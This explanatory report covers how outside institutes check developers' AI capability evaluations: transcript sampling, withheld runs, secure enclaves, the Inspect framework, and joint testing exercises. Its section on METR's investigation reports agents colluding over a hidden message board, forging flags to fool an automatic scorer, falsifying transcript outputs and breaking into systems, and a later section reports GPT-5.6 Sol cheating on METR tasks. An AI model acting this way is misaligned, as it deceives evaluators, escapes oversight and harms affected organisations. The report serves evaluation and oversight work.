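Staff can regrade 200 short answers in full, but some agents' transcripts are millions of words long. For those, the institute has to read a sample and estimate how much error the rest could contain.

If a share *p* of the transcripts contain a grading error and the institute picks *n* at random, the chance that it sees no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When it sees none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, or 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). At any higher error rate, a sample with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time.

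| Transcripts read, none with an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 99 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Dividing three by the number of transcripts gives nearly the same answer for all but the smallest samples. The minimum in the EU's model report is five samples per evaluation, so a regulator who read only those five could not rule out an error rate of 40%.

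The institute should choose the sample size based on how far the score is from the threshold. The company in the example reported a gap of 14 percentage points between its model and the biologists. If 60 random transcripts contained no errors, correcting any grading mistakes in the full set would plausibly raise the model's score by about five points at most, still well short of 55%. If the gap were only three points, the institute would need about 99 transcripts without errors. A single error among the 60 would raise the upper bound on the error rate from 4.9% to about 7.7%. The institute should also find out what caused the error, since the same fault may have affected many other answers.

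The bound covers only errors that readers would notice. If readers catch 80% of grading errors and find none in 60 transcripts, the bound on the true error rate is about 6.1%. The institute can measure the share of errors that readers catch by planting known errors in the sample.

An institute worried about underestimating a model's danger can also sample more efficiently by reading the 118 answers marked wrong first, since only those could raise the model's score. The 30 unfinished answers make up a quarter of the 118 but only 15% of the full set, so a sample of the wrong answers would, on average, include more of them than a sample of the same size from the full set.

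### Samples the developer chose and runs it withheld

The calculation works only if every transcript has the same chance of selection. Suppose a developer has 1,000 transcripts, of which 200 contain grading errors, and gives the institute 60 of the other 800. The institute will find no errors, just as it would if all 1,000 were graded correctly. Because the developer chose the sample, the institute can conclude only that those 60 are correct. As far as it can tell, the other 940 could all contain errors, which would be an error rate of 94%.

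A developer can send an unrepresentative sample without being dishonest. An engineer asked to send examples will naturally choose complete, readable transcripts and leave out unfinished answers. To avoid this, the developer can first give the institute a list of every run, with a digital fingerprint of each file. The institute then draws the sample itself and uses the fingerprints to check whether any file has changed since the list was made.

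Random sampling still cannot reveal runs that the developer left off the list. Suppose the company runs the whole biology test five times and reports only the lowest score. If scores average 50% with a standard deviation of about three points, the reported score will average about 46.5%. The transcripts from that run will all be genuine and correctly graded, so the institute could read every one without finding a fault.

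Selective reporting of this kind has happened with public rankings. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, and published the top scorer. In a test of dangerous abilities, a developer would have more reason to publish the lowest scorer.

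To find missing runs, an institute needs a second record that the company made for another purpose. The computers that run the tests usually keep a log of every job. The institute can draw 100 jobs at random from the log and look for each one in the evidence file. If it finds all 100, no more than about 3% of the logged jobs are likely to be missing from the file. Financial auditors look for unrecorded sales in the same way, by starting from delivery records instead of the accounts. The method fails if someone has removed jobs from the log too, so a log kept by an outside cloud provider is better evidence than one kept by the evaluation team.

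### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of outsiders working from a developer's internal records. It covers the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but some agents with impossible tasks found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the store from which they installed software.

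Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. OpenAI gave them:

- about 1.2 million entries from the main message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 agent transcripts, with the agents' unedited reasoning
- free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the data, which would have cost about $400,000
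- conversations with nine OpenAI researchers

METR took no fee. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly or question the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and the two organisations agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover the training that led to the behaviour, the company's safeguards or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

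METR concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. They hesitated to submit these flags because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained them. OpenAI had not set up that check, so a forged flag would have counted as a successful break-in. An institute could have detected the forgery by regrading the transcripts, but not from the score.

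The agents had also learned to falsify parts of the transcripts. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had faked the result of a command. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A random sample of 60 transcripts would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of these, but a reader might not have recognised the fake. METR's own automated search missed several cases. All the fakes METR saw were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An institute that regrades the transcripts of a model that is good at hacking should therefore ask where the logs were stored and whether the model could have changed them.

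METR's account also shows that a selected sample can be misleading. By the end of the first visit, OpenAI had provided about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how complete this set was, METR drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI found six of the 15 with a more thorough search, then repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

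For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts selected by a simple search for any agent that had used the board. Some were already in the first set. METR drew another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93 of them, and attributed six more to agents in the combined set. One miss in 100 means that agents outside the set probably wrote no more than about 4.7% of the messages. METR discovered the faked commands only on this visit. Without the first completeness check, it might have published a report that did not mention them.

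This check measured only how well the transcripts covered one message board, and agents had also communicated elsewhere. Many transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity, so METR put its coverage of activity on the board at a little over 90%. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or altered messages, but could not rule it out.

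METR also had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although about 5% of the agents in the incident ran on that model. Sol missed a large amount of data when it made an early chart, and it often took the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. METR's staff checked what they could by hand, but they could not rule out that Sol had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version contained more than 100 excerpts of agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 to appear in full. The report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. This helps readers see which conclusions rely on evidence they cannot inspect. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms"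 and called for access like that of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes.

METR has argued for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. It accepts that these could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The six-day investigation supports firm conclusions about what most of the agents did on the board, but provides little evidence about why OpenAI's training produced agents that behaved this way.

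### Checking evidence that someone has to keep secret

Developers have three common reasons for not handing over an evidence file: it contains trade secrets, it contains dangerous information, or the tasks are classified.

Trade secrets are the easiest of these to protect, because the institute does not need to publish what it reads. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including supervised reading rooms, background checks, temporary accounts and logs of the files each visitor opened.

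Transcripts about dangerous biology are harder to handle, because one in which a model corrects a failed experiment with a pathogen could help someone repeat the experiment. If the company blacks out the dangerous steps, the institute can no longer grade whether the model's advice was right. A better arrangement is for two screened biologists to read a random sample of the full transcripts at the company, and to be allowed to take away only their grades and the reasons for them.

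A government institute that sends classified questions to a model on the developer's servers may reveal them to people without clearance. Unclassified questions need protection too, because they can end up in a model's training data. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 models.

Secure enclaves may offer a way to test a model without either side disclosing its secrets. An enclave is a protected area of a computer chip that encrypts everything in its memory, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint of the software it is running. An evaluation in an enclave works roughly as follows:

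1. Both sides check the fingerprint to make sure that the enclave runs the software they agreed on.
2. The developer uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions.
3. Each side inspects the other's code. It may hide some parts, provided that these use only approved operations that cannot send data out.
4. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they have agreed should receive them.

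*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by the non-profit OpenMined, describes a 2024 trial of this with staff from the British institute and Anthropic. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, so neither side had a real secret at stake. On 27 March 2026 CAISI agreed to research such methods with OpenMined. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists intellectual property, data protection and national security as reasons for secrecy. It gives effects on workers and productivity, not dangerous abilities, as examples of what the research might help to measure.

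The first test in which both sides kept real secrets took place in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that outsiders tested a small Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their questions. The research institute AVERI used unreleased questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a test with its own questions, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

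In the pilot, AVERI still had to trust Google in several ways. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that some of Google's code stayed hidden and did not go through the check on approved operations, because rewriting it would have taken too much engineering work. The enclave ran on Google's cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the fingerprint. The protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not working together against the user, but here the cloud provider was also the developer. An institute with classified questions would want a different company, or its own government, to run the computers. The pilot also used a single graphics chip. The largest models need many, and Trask and colleagues have not yet extended the method to clusters of that size.

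An enclave suits new tests better than checks on old ones. An institute could in principle load a developer's transcripts and the institute's own grading program into an enclave and take out only the number of errors. But it would then depend on an automatic grader whose work nobody could check against the transcripts, and it still wouldn't know whether the developer had left out some runs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could help with missing runs by proving that a developer carried out particular tests at regular intervals during training. It could also prove which model a test had used, but institutes can't ask for this hardware today.

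A simpler approach is for the government to hold the test questions itself and have developers submit their models for testing. NIST began a programme of this kind in August 2026 (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). It starts with image analysis in fields such as quantum science, so it does not yet test the abilities that capability thresholds cover.

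### What developers have promised

Companies' safety policies contain few commitments to let anyone repeat their tests. In their scoring of 12 policies, Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 50% for having third parties replicate its capability evaluations, OpenAI and Amazon 25% each, four companies 10%, and the other five 0%. Eight companies scored 0% for commitments on replicating tests of safeguards, and all 12 scored 0% for a commitment not to interfere with the findings.

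The same companies did much better on items that they can fulfil on their own. OpenAI scored 90% for explaining how its elicitation matches the efforts of a likely attacker, and 75% for sharing results with the relevant parties. A reader of its policy could therefore expect to learn the method and the result, but has much less reason to expect that an outsider will have repeated the test. A company can also promise to use outside auditors without promising replication. The Emirati company G42 scored 90% for involving auditors and 0% for replication.

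OpenAI gave METR 1,300 transcripts, far more than a 25% commitment required. But it did so after a public attack on another company, and an institute cannot count on similar openness after an ordinary release.

An institute should therefore agree with the developer on the contents of the evidence file before testing starts, because the company may not keep records that nobody has asked for. The transcripts OpenAI gave to METR did not include the times of individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. METR had to estimate the times from moments when an agent happened to check the clock. Most of its estimates were accurate to within a minute where these checks were frequent, but a few were wrong by hours.

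## Shared test software and common procedures

An institute can decide in advance what an evidence file will contain if everyone uses test software that writes the file automatically. AISI released its test software, Inspect, as open source in May 2024. It now develops Inspect with Meridian Labs, which the software's creator, JJ Allaire, founded. If a developer also uses Inspect, an institute can read, regrade and perhaps rerun the developer's tests without first learning a private system. But a fault in shared code can affect every organisation that uses it, so agreement between their results can be weaker evidence than it seems.

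### One task from start to finish

According to UK AISI's *Inspect* documentation, every test in the software combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset holds the questions and the correct answers. The solver produces an answer, either through a single call to the model or through an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the result.

In 2025, three government bodies used Inspect to run Task 79 of Intercode, a public set of 79 hacking puzzles. To solve it, a model must break RSA, a common form of encryption, three times to find a hidden string called a flag.

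1. Inspect reads the task from the dataset: instructions that name two files, and the correct flag, which the model does not see.
2. It copies the files into a sandbox, where the model's commands cannot affect the rest of the computer.
3. The solver starts an agent, which reasons about the problem, runs a command, looks at the result and repeats. Its tools are a command line and Python.
4. The agent stops when it submits an answer, gives up or reaches a limit on messages, time or computing.
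5. The scorer checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag.
6. Inspect writes a log.

This scorer takes few resources to run and gives consistent results, but it cannot show how the agent got the flag. It would pass an agent that forged a flag, as OpenAI's agents learned to do before the Hugging Face attack.

Free-text answers need a different scorer, often a model. In one of the documentation's examples, the model under test grades its own answers unless the tester specifies a different grader. If the tester overlooks this default, the grader will have the same blind spots as the model being tested.

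### What a second party can do with the log

Inspect writes a log even when a test fails partway, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The log contains each question, the correct answer, the model's output and the score, along with the settings and the computing used. In the log for Task 79, an agent gets an error when it tries to open "encrypt.txt", the name given in the instructions, because the file was called "encrypt.py". *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this mistake directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. With only the scores, all four failures would have looked like a lack of ability.

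When a second party corrects a mark on a saved answer, Inspect keeps the original mark and records who changed it and why. UK AISI's *inspect log* also lists one command that leaves selected answers out of the final score and another that counts them as empty attempts. In the invented biology test, leaving out the 30 answers that the harness cut off would give 82 out of 170 (48%), while counting them as empty attempts would give 82 out of 200 (41%). Both commands are legitimate, so a reviewer needs to check which answers the developer excluded as well as the score.

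The second party reruns a test by exporting the settings from the log and using them with the same task code and model. Inspect records settings changed during the run, which a tester might otherwise forget to mention. However, its command for retrying an interrupted test keeps completed answers, so a retry is not a fresh measurement. A retry also runs code specified in the log, and UK AISI warns users to retry only logs they trust. An institute should therefore retry a developer's logs only on an isolated machine.

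By default, Inspect saves the raw exchange with the model's server only for the first few calls and for errors. An institute that wants every exchange has to ask the developer to change this setting before the test. For several providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, Inspect usually also saves an ID for each request, which an outside tester can use to ask the provider about a particular answer. The IDs are less useful for checking a developer's own tests, because the developer holds both the test logs and the server records.

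The history of corrections is not tamper-proof either. The documentation describes how to open a log, change it and save it again, and someone could do this without using the correction command and leave no trace. The institute therefore still needs digital fingerprints of the files, taken when the test ended.

### Who uses Inspect

UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*, a June 2026 announcement, is the best current evidence on who uses Inspect. Apollo Research abandoned its own framework after trying Inspect for three months and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR has built a platform for larger tests on top of Inspect and contributes code. Other government institutions also use it, but AISI doesn't name them. More than 240 people have contributed to the main program, and a companion library has over 200 ready-made tests.

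The announcement names no frontier developer as a user. Inspect can run some developers' public coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex CLI, but this does not mean Anthropic or OpenAI uses it for the tests reported in their system cards. At present, the clearest benefit of shared test software is that institutes and non-profits can check one another's work.

The announcement introduced the Engineering Playbook, AISI's guide to the equipment and methods needed around a test. It has five parts:

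- **Evaluate** covers the test framework.
- **Isolate** covers running tests safely, with containment that matches the risk.
- **Connect** covers a layer between researchers and model providers that lets an organisation audit its calls and control costs.
- **Run** covers the researcher's machine, data and computing.
- **Scale** covers running the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

If a developer sent all its test calls through a layer like Connect, the layer's records could help an institute find runs missing from the evidence file.

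AISI published the Playbook on 18 June 2026, about five weeks before the July incident in its own cyber tests. AISI knew how to isolate a test but still allowed open internet access, and another organisation could copy the whole system and do the same.

### Why a successful rerun does not confirm a conclusion

In the biology test, an institute might rerun all 200 questions with the developer's task and settings and find that the model answers 80 correctly, or 40%. This is close to the reported 41%, so the developer probably did not invent the score or get it from a lucky run. But the rerun would not expose the problem with the length limit, which would cut off long answers again, because a rerun can reveal only errors that might not recur.

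| Source of error | What shared code and logs settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Task and scoring rule | Everyone uses the same files and the same rule | Whether the task is sound |
| Hosted model | The model's name and usually the provider's request numbers | Whether the provider changed the model behind the name |
| Random variation | The number of attempts and the result of each | Whether there were enough attempts |
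| Computing budget | The limits and the amount used | Whether an attacker would spend more |
| Developer's private tools | What the tools returned, if the developer logs it | How the model performs with tools that outsiders cannot run |
| Leaked tasks | Which questions the test used | Whether the model saw them in training |

Changes to a hosted model are particularly hard to notice. A provider may compress a model to save money or change its settings while the name in the log stays the same. Two organisations could therefore run identical code on what they believe is the same model and get different scores. They could also get matching scores from two versions that both perform worse than the one the developer tested.

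Even if a rerun of the developer's test produces the same score, this does not confirm that the model is below the threshold, because a rerun does not show whether the questions represent what an attacker would have to do.

### The joint testing exercises

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the EU, has tried common procedures in three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, members tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on mathematics, reading comprehension and multilingual knowledge, according to slides from Korea AISI. They found they needed to agree on methods. In the second, they tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages and had problems with imperfect translations and subjective grading.

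The third exercise, which the Network presented in July 2025, tested agents. Its organisers cared more about the methods than about the scores.

| | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia |
| Models | A (larger, closed) and B (smaller, open-weight) | E and F, both openly released |
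| Tasks | 156 in each of nine languages | 40 from Cybench and 79 from Intercode |
| Software | Moonshot, from Singapore | Inspect |

In the fraud tests, human graders and two judge models assessed the same transcripts, so their disagreements came from grading alone. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two judges disagreed with the humans in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. The judges were usually more lenient. When an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question, humans failed it for partly complying, while some judges passed it because the task was unfinished.

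Disagreement on 23% of 156 tasks amounts to about 36 tasks. If the judge were too lenient on 27 of those and too strict on nine, it would overstate the safety score by 18 tasks, or almost 12 percentage points. Two institutes that used this judge on the same transcripts could report the same incorrect score.

Even an accurate score could be misleading. Model B scored better in Farsi than in English on the tasks about sensitive information, but the Canadian team suspected this was only because it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi. The team expected models to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

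In the cybersecurity tests, the three institutes ran a common baseline, and then each varied different settings. Seah and colleagues' main analysis compares models and settings, not institutes, so it doesn't show how closely three teams using the same code would agree, though it does show how much results varied for other reasons.

Chance was one reason results differed. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. If each of those 45 had an even chance of success, two single runs of the benchmark could easily differ by 12 percentage points. With ten attempts per task, that gap would shrink to about four points. In practice, uncertainty fell little after five attempts.

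Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are, affected the two models differently. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's changed little, probably because Model F had two other settings that ruled out improbable words. The report's closing list of findings swaps the two models, as does UK AISI's online summary. The detailed results all show that Model E was more sensitive to temperature, so the mistake probably began in the closing list and was copied into the online summary.

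Faults in the test environment may also have lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. In Task 7, where every attempt failed, an agent could not download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. Seah and colleagues think more capable models would probably have worked around these faults. Any institute that reran the tests in the same environment would have encountered the same faults.

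Readers can also misinterpret a recorded setting. When the testers removed the Python tool, agents often ran Python from the command line instead. A log that listed the command line as the only tool would have been accurate, but a reader might have wrongly concluded that the agent could not use Python.

### The Network's best practice document

The Network completed its first best practice document around its meeting in Seoul in July 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), named after the Network's abbreviation, covers automated tests that other people have already built, mainly tests of capability. Its main recommendations are to:

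- define beforehand what the test should measure, and explain why the chosen tasks measure it
- score every model in the same way, but adapt the prompts to each model if the aim is to find its best performance
- develop prompts and settings on different questions from those that produce the final score
- compare a model grader's marks with human marks on a representative sample
- run several attempts at each question and report the uncertainty
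- keep full logs, including the grader's, with the model version, provider, code version and settings
- read transcripts for cheating, refusals and signs that the model recognised the test
- compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences

Tuning prompts on a separate set of questions keeps testers from fitting a prompt to the final test. As a rule of thumb, NAAIMES suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final score. On a small test, this split makes the final score less precise. With 50 of the 200 biology questions left for the final score, the 95% interval around 41% would run from about 27% to 55%, which includes the biologists' score. An institute with few questions would do better to write new ones for tuning.

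Comparing early results with the developer's scores can reveal that a provider is serving a degraded model. The document suggests setting aside exploratory questions for this, for example two to five, but that is too few to detect anything but a severe fault. A model that should score 60% and a degraded copy that scores 40% would each answer two or three of five questions correctly 58% of the time.

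Checking a developer's score can also introduce bias. If the institute's staff look for mistakes only when their score differs from the developer's, they will miss mistakes that make the two scores agree. They should check matching results just as thoroughly.

The document does not cover tests of safeguards, studies of human uplift or the interpretation of results. An institute that follows every recommendation must still decide for itself whether a score supports a capability determination. The document also leaves problems specific to agents to other guidance, although many of its practices apply to agents. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the Network plans to give agents particular attention next.

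### Asking developers to submit their logs

Institutes could also ask developers to submit test results in a common log format. *Inspect Evals*, the library of ready-made tests, already does something similar on a small scale, asking anyone who reports a faulty test to upload logs that show the problem.

Supporters of a common format expect it to make checking less work, and they are probably right about the early stages. An institute could use one set of programs to find unfinished answers, refusals and discarded attempts in every developer's results. Other organisations' tools could read the files too, as Transluce's analysis program Docent already does with Inspect logs. Experts would still have to judge whether a model's advice on a failed experiment was correct, and a common format would do little to speed that up.

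A common format also cannot reveal runs that the developer left out, so the institute would still need a full list of them.

One objection to public shared tests is that developers may train on them. In tests of dangerous abilities, this could make scores too low as well as too high, because a developer might train its model to refuse those particular questions. This is a good reason to keep the questions private, but private questions can use a common format equally well. An institute could also detect such training by using the format to compare a model's scores on public questions and new ones of equal difficulty. If the model scored 41% on the public questions and 58% on the new ones, the public result would be a poor guide to its ability.

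The objection that shared tools can give all their users the same errors is harder to answer. UK AISI's list of fixes to Inspect includes one for a fault that cut off long responses from Google's Gemini models at an output limit, similar to the fault in the invented biology test. Two institutes that tested Gemini with an affected version could have cut off the same answers and taken their matching scores as confirmation.

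Wide use of a test program should make errors in it rarer, because more people are looking for them. But it also makes the remaining errors harder to detect by comparing organisations' results. Suppose two organisations used separately written programs, each with a 5% chance of a serious scoring fault. If the faults were unrelated, both programs would be faulty only 0.25% of the time. When a fault did occur, it would usually affect only one program, and the scores would probably disagree. If both organisations instead used the same program, with a 2% chance of a fault, both would be wrong 2% of the time, and comparing their scores would not reveal it.

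Sharing the format without requiring the same software would avoid much of this problem. Inspect can print a full description of its log structure, so a developer could keep its private harness and write a program to convert its results to that format. The institute could then run some of its own tests in different software, such as Moonshot, and compare the results.

Conversion can introduce errors. If a developer's private records mark an answer as "cut off" and the common format has no matching field, the converter might record it as a wrong answer. The institute should compare a random sample of the original records with the converted ones. If it finds no differences in 60 records, the converter has probably altered fewer than 5% of all the records.

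## Why independent measurements differ from the developer's

A developer and an institute can keep their logs in the same format and still report different scores. Suppose a developer reports that its new model solved 22% of 200 hacking tasks, and an institute gives the model 100 tasks and gets 31%. Both teams may have worked carefully and honestly. An investigator who wants to explain the gap should check the likely causes in this order:

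| | Possible cause | First check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different model version | Compare the checkpoints, their dates and the safeguards in place |
| 2 | Different tasks | Recalculate both scores on the tasks they share |
| 3 | Different harness | Compare the settings, then swap the harnesses |
| 4 | Different computing budget or elicitation | Count what each side had solved at the same budget |
| 5 | Different scoring rule | Apply both rules to the same transcripts |
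| 6 | Chance | Calculate the standard error of the gap |
| 7 | Contaminated or broken tasks | Have experts review the tasks, and write new ones |
| 8 | A model that recognises the test | Remove the clues that it is a test, and rerun |

The early checks mostly need records that both sides should already have. Calculating whether chance could explain the gap takes minutes, but the result means little until the investigator knows that both sides measured the same thing. The calculation comes before the review of the tasks because that review can take experts weeks, which would be wasted if the gap were only noise.

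Independent and developer results often differ for several reasons at once. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The public version of o3 also differed from the one OpenAI had tested. Outsiders could not work out how much each difference had contributed to the gap.

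### Model version and task set

AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, and got different results. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the earlier checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. This simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps and would take a person about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint, which AISI received later, completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete.

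The difference between the two checkpoints also explains a public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was a large advance in hacking or no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and found that the early checkpoint was very close to GPT-5.5, while the version that Anthropic's partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months). Some of the sceptics had read their results correctly, but those results came from the early checkpoint, which the partners never used.

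Results can also depend on the safeguards in the version tested, because tests of ability usually count a refusal as a failure. OpenAI gave METR both the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version.

Task sets can differ even when both sides name the same benchmark. According to Epoch, OpenAI runs 34 of the 40 environments in CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into websites, and withholds the description of the flaw from the model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, but 13.3% on its public games with the same official harness. Scores also depend on the topics tested. The AI Security Institute found that a model's performance could vary greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area does not reliably predict low scores in others.

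In the example, the investigator might find that the two sets shared 60 tasks and that the model solved 15 of them (25%) in each side's run. On the remaining tasks, the model solved 16 of the institute's 40 (40%) and 29 of the developer's 140 (21%). The institute's extra tasks were probably easier for the model, and both teams may have measured accurately.

### Harness

On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9%. The games come without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, including these:

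| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations. Astra did better with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness, and the run cost less.

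OpenAI had found the likely mechanism with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff, puzzled by the model's low scores, examined its attempts. After every move, the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with summaries, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about one-sixth as much output. OpenAI reports only the combined gain, so readers cannot tell which change mattered more.

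ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness is for comparing models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter is for measuring how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. An institute that wants to know what a capable attacker could do should usually prefer the Provider Adapter figure, because an attacker can use those features too. An institute that wants to compare two companies' models should use the same harness for both.

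Many journalists made that mistake when Astra came out, comparing the 99.9% in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the older model's figure came from the Standard harness, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

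An investigator can isolate the effect of the harness by running the same model on the same tasks in both the developer's harness and the institute's. If the developer will not share its harness, it can run the institute's tasks there and return the transcripts.

### Computing budget and elicitation

A harness also limits how long the model may work. AISI and the security company Irregular set this limit much higher than usual on some of their private hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that raising it from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, let models solve about another 8% of AISI's tasks. Newer models gained more from the increase than older ones, so a limit that once made little difference can now lead a test to understate a model's ability.

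The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. In AISI's example, a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the institute in the hacking example allowed four times as many tokens as the developer, those two doublings could account for about 11 points, more than the nine-point gap.

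An investigator can often use existing logs to check whether the difference in token budgets explains the gap. If the logs record when the model solved each task, the investigator can cut off the institute's long runs at the developer's limit and count the successes. If the institute's score falls from 31% to about 22%, the budget probably explains the gap. This check works less well if the harness shows the model how many tokens it has left, because the model may plan its work around the limit.

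A single run with a budget of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most, but ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 at the average price. AISI has shown gains from larger token budgets only for hacking, and it notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue for all software engineering tasks.

Institutes sometimes choose a low token limit. AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens per task when it tracks progress over time, although it knows this understates what the models can do. Without the cap, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the length of task at which they start to fail. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with the cap, and solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed it. The capped result is useful for comparing models, but a developer could fairly object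 if someone presented it as the most GPT-5.5 can do.

### Scoring rule

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 produced three very different results from one set of runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. It uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In many runs, Sol exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task prohibited. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted these runs:

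| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
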